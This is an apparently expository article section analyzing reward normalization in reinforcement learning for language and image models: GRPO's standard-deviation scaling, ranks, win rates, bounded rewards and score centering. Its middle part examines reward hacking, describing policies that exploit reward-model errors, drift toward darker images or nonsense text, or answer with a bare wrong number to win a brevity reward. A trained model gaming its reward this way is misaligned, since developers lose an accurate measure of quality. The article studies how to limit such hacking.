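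Suppose the policy solves a prompt 10 percent of the time and samples eight answers. All eight are wrong in 43 percent of groups. The remaining groups, which mix right and wrong answers, have an average success rate of 17.6 percent. A right answer should have an advantage of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90, but on average it gets 0.79. For any prompt with a success rate below one in eight, the advantage is too low in every mixed group, because at least one of the eight answers is right and the group mean is therefore at least one in eight. Dividing by the standard deviation does not correct this, because the standard deviation is computed from the same selected groups.

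The finding is narrower than the title suggests. As Yang and colleagues point out, the group mean is an unbiased estimate of the success rate when silent groups are included. In the example, 0.79 is 7/8 of 0.90, which reflects the (G − 1)/G shrinkage that affects every prompt. Wrong answers to the same prompt get −0.17 on average in mixed groups and 0 in silent ones, for an overall average of −0.0875, which is also 7/8 of the correct value of −0.10. The expected update is therefore 7/8 of its proper size for both hard and easy prompts, so neither kind loses influence to the other.

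Selection does give hard prompts more weight if an algorithm keeps resampling the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. The average update from a prompt with a 10 percent success rate would then be about 1.8 times as large, while the update from a prompt with a 50 percent success rate would barely change.

Yang and colleagues also propose a correction that strengthens the signal from hard prompts and weakens it from easy ones. The correction improved results on five mathematics benchmarks. Given the arithmetic above, the benefit may come more from the extra emphasis on hard prompts than from removing an error.

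### Small differences, large advantages

Dividing by σ has a limited effect when rewards are pass-fail. In a group of eight with both passes and failures, σ always lies between 0.33 and 0.50, so the division changes the relative influence of two such groups by a factor of 1.5 at most. Rewards with finer gradations have no such limit.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyze this problem in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, which trains language models to recommend films, books and music using requests on Reddit. Several people reply to a typical request, mostly with different titles. A natural reward for a recommended title is the fraction of repliers who named it. Suppose 40 people replied and the model writes eight lists. At some position, one list has a title that one person named, which earns a reward of 0.025, and the other seven have titles that nobody named, which earn 0.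 Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, the first list gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as if all 40 people had named its title and the reward had been 40 times as large.

Li and colleagues call this a worst case. Training did break down in one run with fractional rewards, where the policy's divergence from its reference rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. But when the researchers controlled the length of the lists and used a different base model, fractional rewards worked as well as pass-fail ones. They still chose a pass-fail reward, under which a title scores 1 if anybody named it, because this keeps the divisor within bounds. It doesn't recover the lost information, since a title that one person named scores the same as a unanimous choice even before normalization.

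The problem is worse with learned reward models than in this example, because their scores almost never tie. If eight answers are equally good, a pass-fail checker gives them all the same reward, so every advantage is zero. A reward model gives them eight slightly different scores, and the division scales those differences up to the usual size. In a group of two, a Bradley–Terry gap of 0.01, at which judges are almost evenly split, gives the same advantages as a gap of 1. Random errors tend to cancel over many prompts, but a slight, consistent preference for longer answers would make every group of equally good answers push the policy toward length as strongly as if the preference were large.

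Gnani's engineers left out the division for this reason when they trained their judge. The judge reads two responses, gives each a helpfulness score and picks the better one. It earns 4 points for picking correctly and loses points according to how far its scores are from the reference scores. In 78 percent of groups, all the sampled verdicts favored the same response, so they differed only in the accuracy of their scores. Suppose two correct verdicts earn 3.9 and 3.8. The division would make their advantages 1 and −1, as if one had been right and the other wrong, while centering alone makes them 0.05 and −0.05.

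The company kept the division in some of its training, including the GRPO training that produced its released model. An unreleased version also kept the division but set a floor of 0.05 on the divisor. With rewards of 0.80 and 0.81, the floor gives advantages of about −0.1 and 0.1 instead of −1 and 1, while groups with a wide spread are unaffected. Raj and colleagues present these measures as precautions and explain their reasons, but several other settings changed along with the floor, so their results do not show how much the floor helped.

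### Scaling by the group or by the batch

Another option is to subtract each group's own mean but divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which covers many prompts. In the earlier example from Whitfill and Slocum, fixing a dangerous medical error is worth 100 units and a stylistic improvement is worth 0.2. Suppose a batch consists of one prompt for each case, each prompt has one good and one bad answer, and both bad answers have a reward of 0.

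| Normalization | Medical advantages | Style advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract group mean only | ±50 | ±0.1 |
| Also divide by group's standard deviation | ±1 | ±1 |
| Also divide by batch's standard deviation | ±1.16 | ±0.0023 |

Group scaling removes the difference in importance between the prompts, which is the information Whitfill and Slocum paid their labelers to provide. Batch scaling keeps the 500-to-1 ratio and removes only the overall scale, so the same learning rate also works for a reward model with scores three times as large.

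Group scaling provides a different kind of stability by preventing any one prompt from dominating a batch. If the 100 in the table were a reward model's mistake, under batch scaling this one error would leave the style prompt with almost no influence. Batch scaling also makes the style prompt's advantages depend on which other prompts share its batch; without the medical prompt, they would be ±1. In a batch of hundreds of responses, a single group usually has much less effect.

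If batch scaling computes the batch's spread from raw Bradley–Terry scores, the arbitrary constants c(x) inflate it. For example, a prompt whose scores are all near 1,000 shrinks the other prompts' advantages. Computing the spread after subtracting each group's mean avoids this.

Li and colleagues compared the two methods directly. With pass-fail rewards and a model of 2 billion parameters, group scaling recovered 22.5 percent of the titles that people had suggested, and batch scaling recovered 21.8 percent. The methods showed no real difference with models of 4 and 9 billion parameters.

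The two scaling methods differed more clearly when rewards were fractional. Under batch scaling, the model's recall on validation data rose steadily as the reward averaged over more of the people who replied, for a total gain of 1.4 percentage points. Under group scaling, recall rose with up to four people but fell when the average included everyone. The researchers suspect amplification by group scaling, because averaging over more people produces smaller fractions. These runs drew requests with many replies more often, which would make the problem worse. When training drew every request equally often, averaging over everyone worked well under group scaling too.

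### Replacing rewards with ranks

Ranks carry the erasure furthest. Standardized rewards still show whether the best answer was far ahead of the second or only just ahead, while ranks show only the order. Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue for ranks in *From Absolute to Relative*, with two formulas. In both, r is an answer's rank, with 1 the best, and r_max is the lowest rank in the group. Where no program can check the answers, the reward is

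(r_max − r) / (r_max − 1),

which spaces the answers evenly from 1 down to 0. Where a program can check them, the reward is

correctness + τ × tanh(r_max / r − 1),

where correctness is 1 or 0 and τ is 0.1 in the experiments. The bonus is almost 0.1 for the best answer and 0 for the worst, so it can break ties but cannot lift a wrong answer above a right one.

The case for ranks is that a reward model sometimes gives an extreme score. Suppose four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 30. GRPO gives them advantages of −0.66, −0.58, −0.49 and 1.73, so it discourages the second-best answer almost as much as the worst. With evenly spaced ranks, the advantages are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34, because the outlier no longer pushes the other answers' advantages close together. This limits the damage if the 30 was a mistake, but if it was an accurate score for an outstanding answer, ranks discard the most important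 information about the group, which is how much better that answer was than the rest. The paper's theoretical argument for ranks is that they limit the variance of the rewards, but GRPO already sets the variance to 1 by dividing by the standard deviation.

Ranks also end silent groups, but they can cause training to penalize correct answers. If six of eight answers are right, the fifth-ranked answer is correct but gets a reward of 3/7, or 0.43, under the evenly spaced formula. That is below the group's mean of 0.5, so training would make the answer less likely. The tie-breaking formula has the same problem when all eight answers are right, because the division stretches the small bonuses to full size and the last-ranked answer gets −1.58.

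Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages so that a right answer gets at least −0.001 and a wrong answer at most 0.001. They also rank every right answer above every wrong one, and much shorter right answers above longer ones. A ranking model, which reads four answers together and outputs their order, determines the rest of the order.

The table shows average accuracy on eight mathematics and two logic benchmarks for two models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason.

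| Method | Math, 1.5B model | Logic, 1.5B model | Math, 8B model | Logic, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Dr. GRPO | 53.7% | 11.7% | 63.0% | 49.0% |
| DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 64.2% | 63.3% |
| Ranks plus correctness | 55.4% | 24.8% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| Ranks only | 55.5% | 18.8% | 64.1% | 61.9% |

Ranks with correctness beat all three other methods in every column. Removing GRPO's division, as Dr. GRPO does, made almost no difference in mathematics.

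In the cleanest comparison on writing tasks, converting an existing reward model's scores to ranks and changing nothing else raised results on a writing benchmark from 72.9 to 73.6 with one reward model and from 73.1 to 74.7 with another. The new ranking model reached 81.3, but it differs from the other two in its training data as well as its output, so most of that gain is weak evidence about the effect of ranks.

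Two further results suggest that much of the benefit in mathematics comes from using silent groups rather than from fine distinctions between answers. Niu and colleagues kept right answers above wrong ones but ordered the answers within each class at random. Average accuracy on four benchmarks was 36.3 percent with GRPO, 37.5 with random order and 38.0 with the trained ranking model, so random order produced about 70 percent of the gain. They also varied the group size. Ranks beat GRPO by a percentage point with eight answers per prompt, but both averaged 55.4 percent with sixteen, when fewer groups are silent.

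The clipping may explain how a random order can help. When every answer in a group is right, clipping removes nearly all the penalties and keeps the rewards, so training reinforces right answers whichever ones rank high. When every answer is wrong, clipping removes the rewards and keeps the penalties. Plain GRPO learns nothing from either group because it only compares the answers with each other. The clipping rule compares each answer with a fixed standard of correctness, so part of the signal is absolute even though the method is relative.

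## Do relative rewards reduce reward hacking?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without raising the quality it stands for. Researchers have proposed two kinds of relative reward to limit it. One compares each response with a fixed reference answer and levels off once the response is clearly better. The other ranks the current policy's responses against each other. Comparison with a fixed reference can delay hacking considerably, mainly because it limits the reward for extreme scores. The evidence that ranking helps is weaker, and under either method a response that the scorer wrongly rates highest still gets the highest reward.

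### How measured reward and quality come apart

Tracking true quality throughout training would take many human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model instead of people. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of responses. They then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold model's score rose and then fell, a pattern they call overoptimization.

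They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

d(a − b d) for best-of-n sampling, and

d(a − b log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the proxy. The first curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

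Proxies with more parameters or more training data allowed higher gold scores, but a KL penalty did not. At any given divergence, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so it worked like stopping training early. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Random error in the proxy cannot explain the fall. Suppose the proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Responses that score 4 points above average then have a true quality 2 points above average, on average, and those that score 8 above have a true quality 4 above. Expected quality keeps rising with the score, at half the rate. The proxies must therefore make more systematic errors at high scores, probably because training leads the policy to responses unlike any in the comparison data.

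More data raises the achievable gain only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. With ten times as many comparisons, it would therefore be worth optimizing for only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

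Learning from comparisons does not prevent overoptimization, which occurred in both studies even though their proxies were trained on comparisons. Leaving out the reward model does not prevent it either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO and similar methods follow the curve Gao found for reinforcement learning. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

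### Rewards measured against a reference answer

If high scores are the least trustworthy, a natural response is to make them count for less. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a way to do this from the Bradley–Terry model. They call a response good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. The chance of this is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's reward. The aim is a policy that writes what the starting policy would write, given that the response is good. Such a policy multiplies each response's original probability by its chance of being good. With β = 1, the best KL-penalized policy multiplies it by exp(reward), so the reward has to be

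log σ(r − r_ref).

Suppose one response beats the reference 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Few people would notice the difference, but training on raw Bradley–Terry rewards multiplies the ratio of the second response's probability to the first's by 10. Training on the transformed reward multiplies that ratio by 1.01.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes *Preference As Reward* (PAR), which leaves out the logarithm. The reward is σ(r − r_ref) itself, averaged over one or more reference answers from the starting model. Gaps of 1, 4 and 8 give rewards of 0.73, 0.98 and 0.9997, so doubling the gap from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02. The table shows how much one more point of raw score adds to the reward under each method.

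| Raw score minus reference | Sigmoid | Sigmoid: gain from one more point | Log-sigmoid: gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |

The sigmoid and log-sigmoid treat very good answers alike but differ on very bad ones. Improving a terrible answer to a merely poor one earns little extra reward under the sigmoid, but almost a full point for each point of improvement under the log-sigmoid.

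Wang and Nagpal's group tested the log-sigmoid on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. For helpfulness, the reference was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on the prompt. For harmlessness, it was the score of a stock refusal such as "I can't answer that". Two judge models rated the results above those of ordinary training at every level of KL divergence. Ordinary training also taught the policy to format answers as lists and to tell people to consult a doctor or lawyer, whether or not this helped. Both were much less common with the transformed reward.

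Fu and colleagues compared PAR with ordinary training and seven other remedies on Gemma 2 2B. They used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that trains a second network, the critic, to predict future rewards. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. The last column uses the checkpoint that had the highest win rate on separate test prompts.

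| Method | After one epoch | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Penalty on large scores when training the reward model | 0.0% | 69.4% |
| Separate outputs for length and quality | 0.0% | 69.0% |
| Standardize by running mean and standard deviation | 0.0% | 69.9% |
| Clip to one running standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log-sigmoid with reference | 47.6% | 72.2% |
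| Average the weights of five reward models | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescale by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The model trained with raw rewards collapsed completely. When asked for presentation slides about computer chips in aerospace, it wrote about "captivating cosmic threads" and "celestial gardens". PAR avoided this collapse. The two closest methods deteriorated during a second epoch, but PAR did not.

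Every method produced about equally good models at its best. PAR's last checkpoint scored higher than its supposed best one, so differences of a point or two mean little. According to the paper's abstract, PAR is at least 5 points ahead of its competitors, but in the table it leads minimum–maximum rescaling by 3.8 points, or 4.4 without the length adjustment. The real advantage is that developers have longer to stop training before quality falls, which matters when they can't measure quality reliably during training. If they could, they would do nearly as well by using raw rewards and stopping at the right time.

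Fu and colleagues expect hacking to appear eventually even with PAR, and the formula for the optimal policy shows why. The sigmoid differs by only 0.0177 between gaps of 4 and 8, but dividing by their KL penalty weight, β = 0.005, gives about 3.5. The optimal policy would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the response with the larger gap by exp(3.5), or about 34. With β = 1, the factor would be 1.02. A bounded reward limits the final policy only if the KL penalty is large enough relative to the reward; otherwise it mostly slows the approach to that policy.

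The weak penalty may also help explain why the log-sigmoid did badly in this experiment but well in the earlier one. Wang and Nagpal's group tried many penalty weights and compared policies at similar divergences, while Fu's group used one low weight for every method.

### Is it the bound or the reference?

PAR both limits the reward and measures it relative to a reference answer. The experiments allow a rough separation of the effects of these two changes.

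Subtracting a reference reward without bounding the result does not help. Wang, Nagpal and their colleagues tried it and got the same results as with raw rewards, as expected from shift invariance.

Bounding rewards can reduce hacking even without a reference. When Fu and colleagues capped raw rewards at 5, hacking decreased, and a lower cap reduced it further. But a sigmoid without a reference did much worse than PAR, and a log-sigmoid without one did worse than no transformation.

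Subtracting a reference answer's score helps because it removes the arbitrary constant c(x). Suppose ordinary answers to one prompt score around 0 and similar answers to another score around 8, only because training gave the two prompts different constants. A sigmoid of the raw score is steepest at 0, so the policy learns quickly from the first prompt. On the second, every answer already gets a reward of about 0.999, so the policy learns almost nothing. Subtracting the reference score puts the steep part of the curve where the starting policy's answers are. One reference answer per prompt worked about as well as ten.

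So the bound limits hacking, and the reference puts the bound in a sensible place, but the bound must also stay there. Clipping rewards to within one standard deviation of the running mean failed completely in Fu's experiment. The running mean rises with the policy's scores, which raises the ceiling.

Even a well-placed sigmoid may level off too late. In Fu's data, the reward model's average predicted chance of beating the reference agreed well with the judge's verdicts until it reached about 0.8. Beyond that, the true win rate fell. A chance of 0.8 corresponds to a reward gap of 1.4, where the sigmoid's slope is still 64 percent of its maximum. Wang and Nagpal use a high reference, the 85th percentile, so their sigmoid levels off even later.

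Part of PAR's benefit may also be specific to PPO. Fu and colleagues think that very large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable, which then distorts the policy's updates. GRPO has no critic, and with it they saw no hacking even with raw rewards, and PAR improved the results only slightly. However, hacking can still occur with GRPO. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports the same rise and fall in quality in models trained for legal reasoning, more because the models switched to a different kind of output than because they lost ability.

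### Win rates in place of scores

The clearest evidence for ranking the current policy's outputs against each other comes from image generation. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model, using GRPO with several reward models that score one image at a time. With HPSv2 as the reward model, the scores kept rising, but the colors became garish and image quality collapsed after about 160 steps. With UnifiedReward, the images turned unnaturally dark.

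The researchers blame reward hacking on GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. Eight images generated from the same prompt often look alike and get nearly identical scores, and the division magnifies the small differences into what they call an illusory advantage. HPSv2's scores were more tightly bunched than UnifiedReward's, and hacking did appear sooner with HPSv2.

Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with win rates. A second kind of reward model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of the others it beats. GRPO then standardizes these win rates as usual. With eight pictures, this takes 28 comparisons per prompt, and the time spent on rewards rose from 3 to 7 seconds per training step.

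On UniGenBench, a benchmark the same researchers built, the model trained on win rates scored 69.46 percent, 5.84 points higher than the model trained on UnifiedReward's scores, which got 63.62. But the two models also used different scorers, since the win rates came from UnifiedReward-Think, a separate model that compares images in pairs. Another experiment isolates the effect of ranking by converting UnifiedReward's own scores into win rates.

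| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval, an outside benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.30% | 62.92% |
| UnifiedReward's scores | 63.62% | 67.28% |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward's scores | 64.32% | 68.13% |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46% | 70.53% |

Of the 5.84-point gain in prompt following, 0.70 came from converting scores to win rates and 5.14 from changing the scorer. Even the 0.70 is uncertain, since the paper elsewhere gives the original model a score of 60.97 instead of 61.30. The conversion visibly reduced the drift toward dark images, which is better evidence for ranking than the benchmark scores are. The researchers conclude that relative comparison is the key to stability. Their results support that for the dark images, but most of the gain in prompt following came from the better scorer.

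Win rates also cannot fix the illusory advantage in the way the paper suggests. The paper argues that they spread a group's rewards over the whole range from 0 to 1, which makes the standard deviation larger. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages always have a standard deviation of 1. If the comparisons rank eight pictures consistently, the win rates are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and the advantages run from −1.53 to 1.53 whether the pictures are nearly identical or range from awful to superb. Near-ties therefore have at least as much influence as before.

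The conversion does change the spacing within a group, as the ranks described earlier do. If the order is consistent, the best of eight pictures gets an advantage of at most 1.53, whereas an outlier could get 2.65 without the conversion. This may be why the images deteriorated less, though the paper does not test it.

Relative rewards still reflect the comparer's biases. When Wang, Li and colleagues flipped 10 percent of the comparisons at random, the benchmark score fell only to 67.92. But random flips tend to cancel out, while a consistent preference for dark or saturated pictures would affect every group in the same direction. The text judges described earlier were, if anything, more easily swayed by an assertive tone when they compared answers than when they scored them separately.

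A policy can also find mistakes in a model that compares responses. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained language models to write pairs of responses on which several preference models disagreed. In small experiments with a synthetic judge in place of people, the trained models produced more pairs on which the preference models disagreed strongly and their combined preference was the opposite of the judge's clear preference. The researchers wanted to collect such pairs for human labeling, but a policy trained to increase its reward could find the same errors.

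### The highest score still wins

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, object that standardization never changes the order of the scores in a group, so a trick that earns the highest score also earns the highest advantage. The same is true of the sigmoid, the log-sigmoid and win rates computed from scores. These transformations change how strongly training favors the trick over an honest answer, but training still favors it.

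The objection is correct for responses to a single prompt, but it is weaker for whole policies, because one network has to answer every prompt. Suppose an honest policy scores 2 points above the reference on every prompt. A hacking policy scores 10 points above it on a fifth of prompts, where a trick works, and only 0.5 above it on the rest. The hacking policy has the higher average raw reward, 2.4 versus 2. If each score is passed through a sigmoid before averaging, the honest policy has the higher average, 0.88 versus 0.70. A bound can therefore make a policy that relies on a few extreme scores rank below an honest one, even though it never reorders the answers to any one prompt. It doesn't protect against a trick that works on every prompt.

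Researchers also disagree about whether standardization helps or harms when one score is extreme. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared algorithms on a reward with a deliberately exploitable template. A 2-billion-parameter model exploited the template much less under GRPO than under RLOO, which does not divide by the standard deviation. The paper recommends GRPO when a reward is unreliable. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), however, warns that GRPO gives a spurious extreme score a disproportionately large advantage.

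Standardizing rewards can limit the damage from a mistaken score, but it doesn't correct the mistake. If seven responses score 0 and one scores 1,000, RLOO gives the outlier an advantage of 1,000, while GRPO, which standardizes, gives it only 2.65. But 2.65 is also the largest advantage any response can get in a group of eight, and a response can get it from a mistaken score as easily as from an accurate one. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by scoring each response in two ways and giving less weight to scores that the second assessment doesn't support. The second assessment adds information about which scores to trust, which rescaling a single set of scores can't provide.

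Umer and colleagues instead use a preference model that compares responses along several dimensions. They standardize each response's result on each dimension within the group, then add up the standardized results. They hope that a response that gains on one dimension, such as length, will lose on the others. A controller also reduces the weight of any dimension that starts to dominate.

They trained Llama 3 8B this way and compared it with ordinary GRPO on a Bradley–Terry reward. After three epochs, the ordinary version's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 had peaked and then fallen to 41.9 percent, while their version reached 56.5 percent with shorter answers. When they cut their model to a single dimension, the win rate was 44.2 percent. That version still scored each response relative to the rest of its group, so comparison alone explains little of the 14.6-point lead.

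They also prove that their method rejects a response that exploits one dimension, but only if its losses on the other dimensions, after weighting, exceed its gain on that one. With three equally weighted dimensions, a response that gains 1.5 on length is rejected if it loses 1 on each of the others, but preferred if it loses only 0.5 on each. When they contrast their method with a single score, they assume that the single score favors the exploit, but one that gave enough weight to the losses would also reject it. They acknowledge that standardizing each dimension separately amplifies any biases in the preference model.

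Standardizing several rewards separately can also fail badly. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained language models on mathematics with separate rewards for correct answers and short ones. A bare guess reliably earns the reward for brevity, while a correct answer is harder to produce. Simply adding the rewards led one model to answer a problem with only a wrong number. Standardizing each reward within the group before adding led to the same kind of collapse. Their proof relies on the observation by Umer's group that a response's standardized advantage never falls when its own reward rises.

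Their remedy rewards brevity only when the answer is correct, so a short wrong answer earns no more than a long wrong one. With this rule, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 58 percent of problems within four attempts, compared with 22 percent when the two rewards were added together. Its answers were also 44 percent shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone.

### Fixed and moving reference points

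As training goes on, comparing a response with a fixed reference answer has very different effects from comparing it with the current policy's other responses. Suppose two responses in a group always have raw scores one point apart, while the policy's scores rise steadily above the reference's.

| Scores above the reference | Sigmoid rewards | Advantages after subtracting the mean | Advantages after also dividing by the standard deviation |
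|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.500 and 0.731 | ±0.116 | ±1 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.982 and 0.993 | ±0.006 | ±1 |
| 8 and 9 | 0.9997 and 0.9999 | ±0.0001 | ±1 |

With a fixed reference and no division, the incentive to raise the score fades. Once both responses are far better than the reference, another point of score counts about a thousandth as much as it did at the start. A developer would want this if the remaining points come mostly from errors in the reward model.

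When the policy competes with itself, the incentive stays just as strong as the policy improves, because one of the two responses still wins and the other loses. The win rates are 1 and 0 in every row, and standardization again makes them ±1. This is useful while the scorer can still recognize real improvements, which a fixed reference would stop rewarding. Once the scorer can't recognize them, the constant incentive becomes dangerous, because training then rewards exploiting the scorer's errors as strongly as it once rewarded improvement.

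The last column shows that group standardization can undo the sigmoid's compression of rewards. The sigmoid shrinks the gap between the two responses to almost nothing, and dividing by the group's standard deviation restores it to full size. This may be another reason Fu et al. gained so little from PAR under GRPO.

Some of the sigmoid's effect remains after standardization when a group's scores are far apart. For responses 0, 4 and 8 points above the reference, standardizing the raw scores gives advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the scores first pass through a sigmoid, the advantages are −1.41, 0.67 and 0.74, so the 8-point response has only a slightly larger advantage than the 4-point one.

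It also matters where the algorithm applies the KL penalty. In Fu's version of PPO, the penalty is part of the reward. As the sigmoid levels off, the penalty becomes relatively large and restrains the policy. Any later rescaling affects both equally. GRPO usually standardizes the reward first and subtracts the penalty separately. This restores the reward to the same scale at every step, so the penalty doesn't grow relative to it.

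Developers who want a sigmoid's damping under GRPO could leave out the division or set a floor on the divisor, as Gnani's engineers did for other reasons. With a floor of 0.05, the advantages in the table's second row would be about ±0.11 instead of ±1, and those in the third about ±0.002. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation would preserve the damping only while some prompts still have wide reward gaps, because once rewards have leveled off on every prompt, the batch's standard deviation is tiny too.

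### When every response has the same flaw

If all eight pictures in a group are too dark and the scorer wrongly adds a bonus b to each, subtracting the group's average score cancels the bonus. The advantages would be the same if a corrected scorer subtracted b from each picture instead. Training therefore neither reinforces the darkness nor removes it.

Before that point, the flaw spreads. If a share p of the policy's responses have the flaw and the algorithm subtracts only the mean, the expected push toward it is p(1 − p) × b. This push is strongest when half the responses have the flaw and shrinks to zero as the share approaches one. When 99 percent of responses have it, 92 percent of groups of eight contain only flawed responses. A bias toward a yes-or-no feature can therefore spread that feature to nearly all of a policy's responses, after which the bias barely affects the advantages.

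Even if every picture is too dark, though, some are darker than others, and a scorer that favors darkness will keep giving the darker ones a higher advantage. A moving reference point lets this continue indefinitely. With a fixed reference and a sigmoid, and no division to restore the gaps between scores, the pressure toward darker pictures weakens once they score far above the reference.

If every response has the same flaw, an absolute reward would not correct it any more than a relative one would. A penalty that falls equally on every response acts like a baseline, so it has no expected effect on training, whether or not the algorithm compares the responses. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) describes VGPO, which adds an absolute term to the group comparison so that the signal does not vanish when all samples score about the same. But if every sample has the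 flaw, such a term provides no information about how to avoid it. The policy has to produce at least one response without the flaw, or something outside the comparison has to move the policy away from the flaw. A KL penalty can do this if the starting policy seldom had the flaw.

An absolute score, or a comparison with a fixed reference, makes reward hacking easier to notice. The average win rate within a group is always 50 percent, whether the pictures improve or all turn dark, because each comparison has one winner and one loser. If they all turned dark, their average win rate against pictures from the original model would fall, as long as the judge does not favor dark pictures as the scorer does.

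## Can reward scores be compared across prompts?

An absolute score helps developers notice reward hacking only if it means about the same thing from one prompt to the next. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't ensure this, because they leave each prompt's constant c(x) undetermined. Using such scores to choose between answers to different prompts could go wrong in the same way as people's choices did in the transfer tests. Current reward models' scores still contain useful information across prompts, even when the models learned only from comparisons, and training on ratings adds more. But the scores also vary between prompts for reasons unrelated to quality, and developers may lose the useful information if they change how they use the reward.

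### Which decisions need a common scale

Picking the best of several answers to one prompt does not require a scale shared across prompts, since adding the same constant to every answer's score does not change which score is highest. Comparing two policies on the same prompts with the same reward model does not require one either, because each prompt's constant shifts both policies' average scores equally.

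Other decisions depend on comparing answers to different prompts. A developer who filters training data may keep the highest-scoring answers from a large collection. A company may set a minimum score to keep bad answers from reaching users. A system with limited computing time may make extra attempts at the prompts where its best answer so far is poor. If all its attempts at a prompt are poor, it should decline to answer or pass the question to a person, but a rule that only picks the best attempt will still return a bad answer.

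For uses like these, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends an extra calibration layer that converts scores into probabilities. The layer would have to use the prompt as well as the score. Otherwise, if a poor answer to one prompt and an excellent answer to another both scored 4, they would get the same probability.

Centering, a common way to remove the constants, subtracts each prompt's average score. Suppose a developer wants to keep three of six answers, and the reward model's scores happen to equal human ratings on a scale from 0 to 4.

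| Prompt | Score | Score after centering | Kept by score | Kept after centering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 4 | +0.67 | Yes | Yes |
| Easy | 3 | −0.33 | Yes | No |
| Easy | 3 | −0.33 | Yes | No |
| Hard | 2 | +1 | No | Yes |
| Hard | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Hard | 0 | −1 | No | No |

Centering preserves the order of the answers to each prompt, but the average rating of the kept answers falls from 3.33 to 2.33. If the reward model had instead added a meaningless 5 points to every answer to the hard prompt, selecting by raw score would keep the three answers to that prompt, with an average rating of 1, and centering would raise the average to 2.33. Centering therefore does harm when prompt averages mostly reflect quality and helps when they mostly reflect arbitrary constants.

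### What centering costs in practice

In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested which of these cases describes real reward models. They used 378 prompts from the HelpSteer data set, each with four answers that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters scored all 1,512 answers, and the researchers kept the 30 percent with the highest scores. They then repeated the selection after centering the scores. They estimated each prompt's average from twelve other answers written by two small language models, so no answer affected its own baseline.

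Without centering, the kept answers had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for answers picked at random and 3.73 for the best possible selection. Centering lowered the average for all six models.

| Reward model | Learned from | Kept answers replaced | Rating of answers added | Rating of answers removed | Change in average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 (Qwen3) | Comparisons | 50% | 2.65 | 3.31 | −0.33 |
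| Skywork (Llama 3.1) | Comparisons | 50% | 2.71 | 3.24 | −0.26 |
| Tulu 3 | Comparisons | 38% | 2.76 | 3.15 | −0.15 |
| URM | Ratings | 31% | 2.79 | 3.27 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM | Ratings | 28% | 2.84 | 3.30 | −0.13 |
| DPA | Ratings | 23% | 2.92 | 3.21 | −0.07 |

The change equals the share of answers replaced times the difference in rating between those added and those removed. For the first model, the change is 0.50 × (2.65 − 3.31) = −0.33. This model had beaten random selection by 0.45 points, so centering removed about three-quarters of its advantage.

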